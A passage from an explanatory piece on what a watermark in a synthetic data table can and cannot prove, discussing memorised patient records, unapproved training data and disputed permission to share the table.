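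A detected watermark also doesn't show that a table protects privacy or was lawfully sourced. If the generator had memorised a patient's record and reproduced it, the copied row could carry the watermark along with the invented ones. The mark would also be present if the contractor had trained on records without the approval it needed. The hospital's successful test could then be evidence against it, because the test would connect it to a table that nobody should have made.

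Whoever holds the rows may also have permission to use them. The insurer's licence might allow it to pass the table to a subcontractor, or the hospital might have agreed to a wider release and forgotten to record it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence about generated images and video, recommends that a claim include permission records, known sources of error and a way for the other party to respond. The insurer might respond with an email from the hospital's data office approving the transfer.
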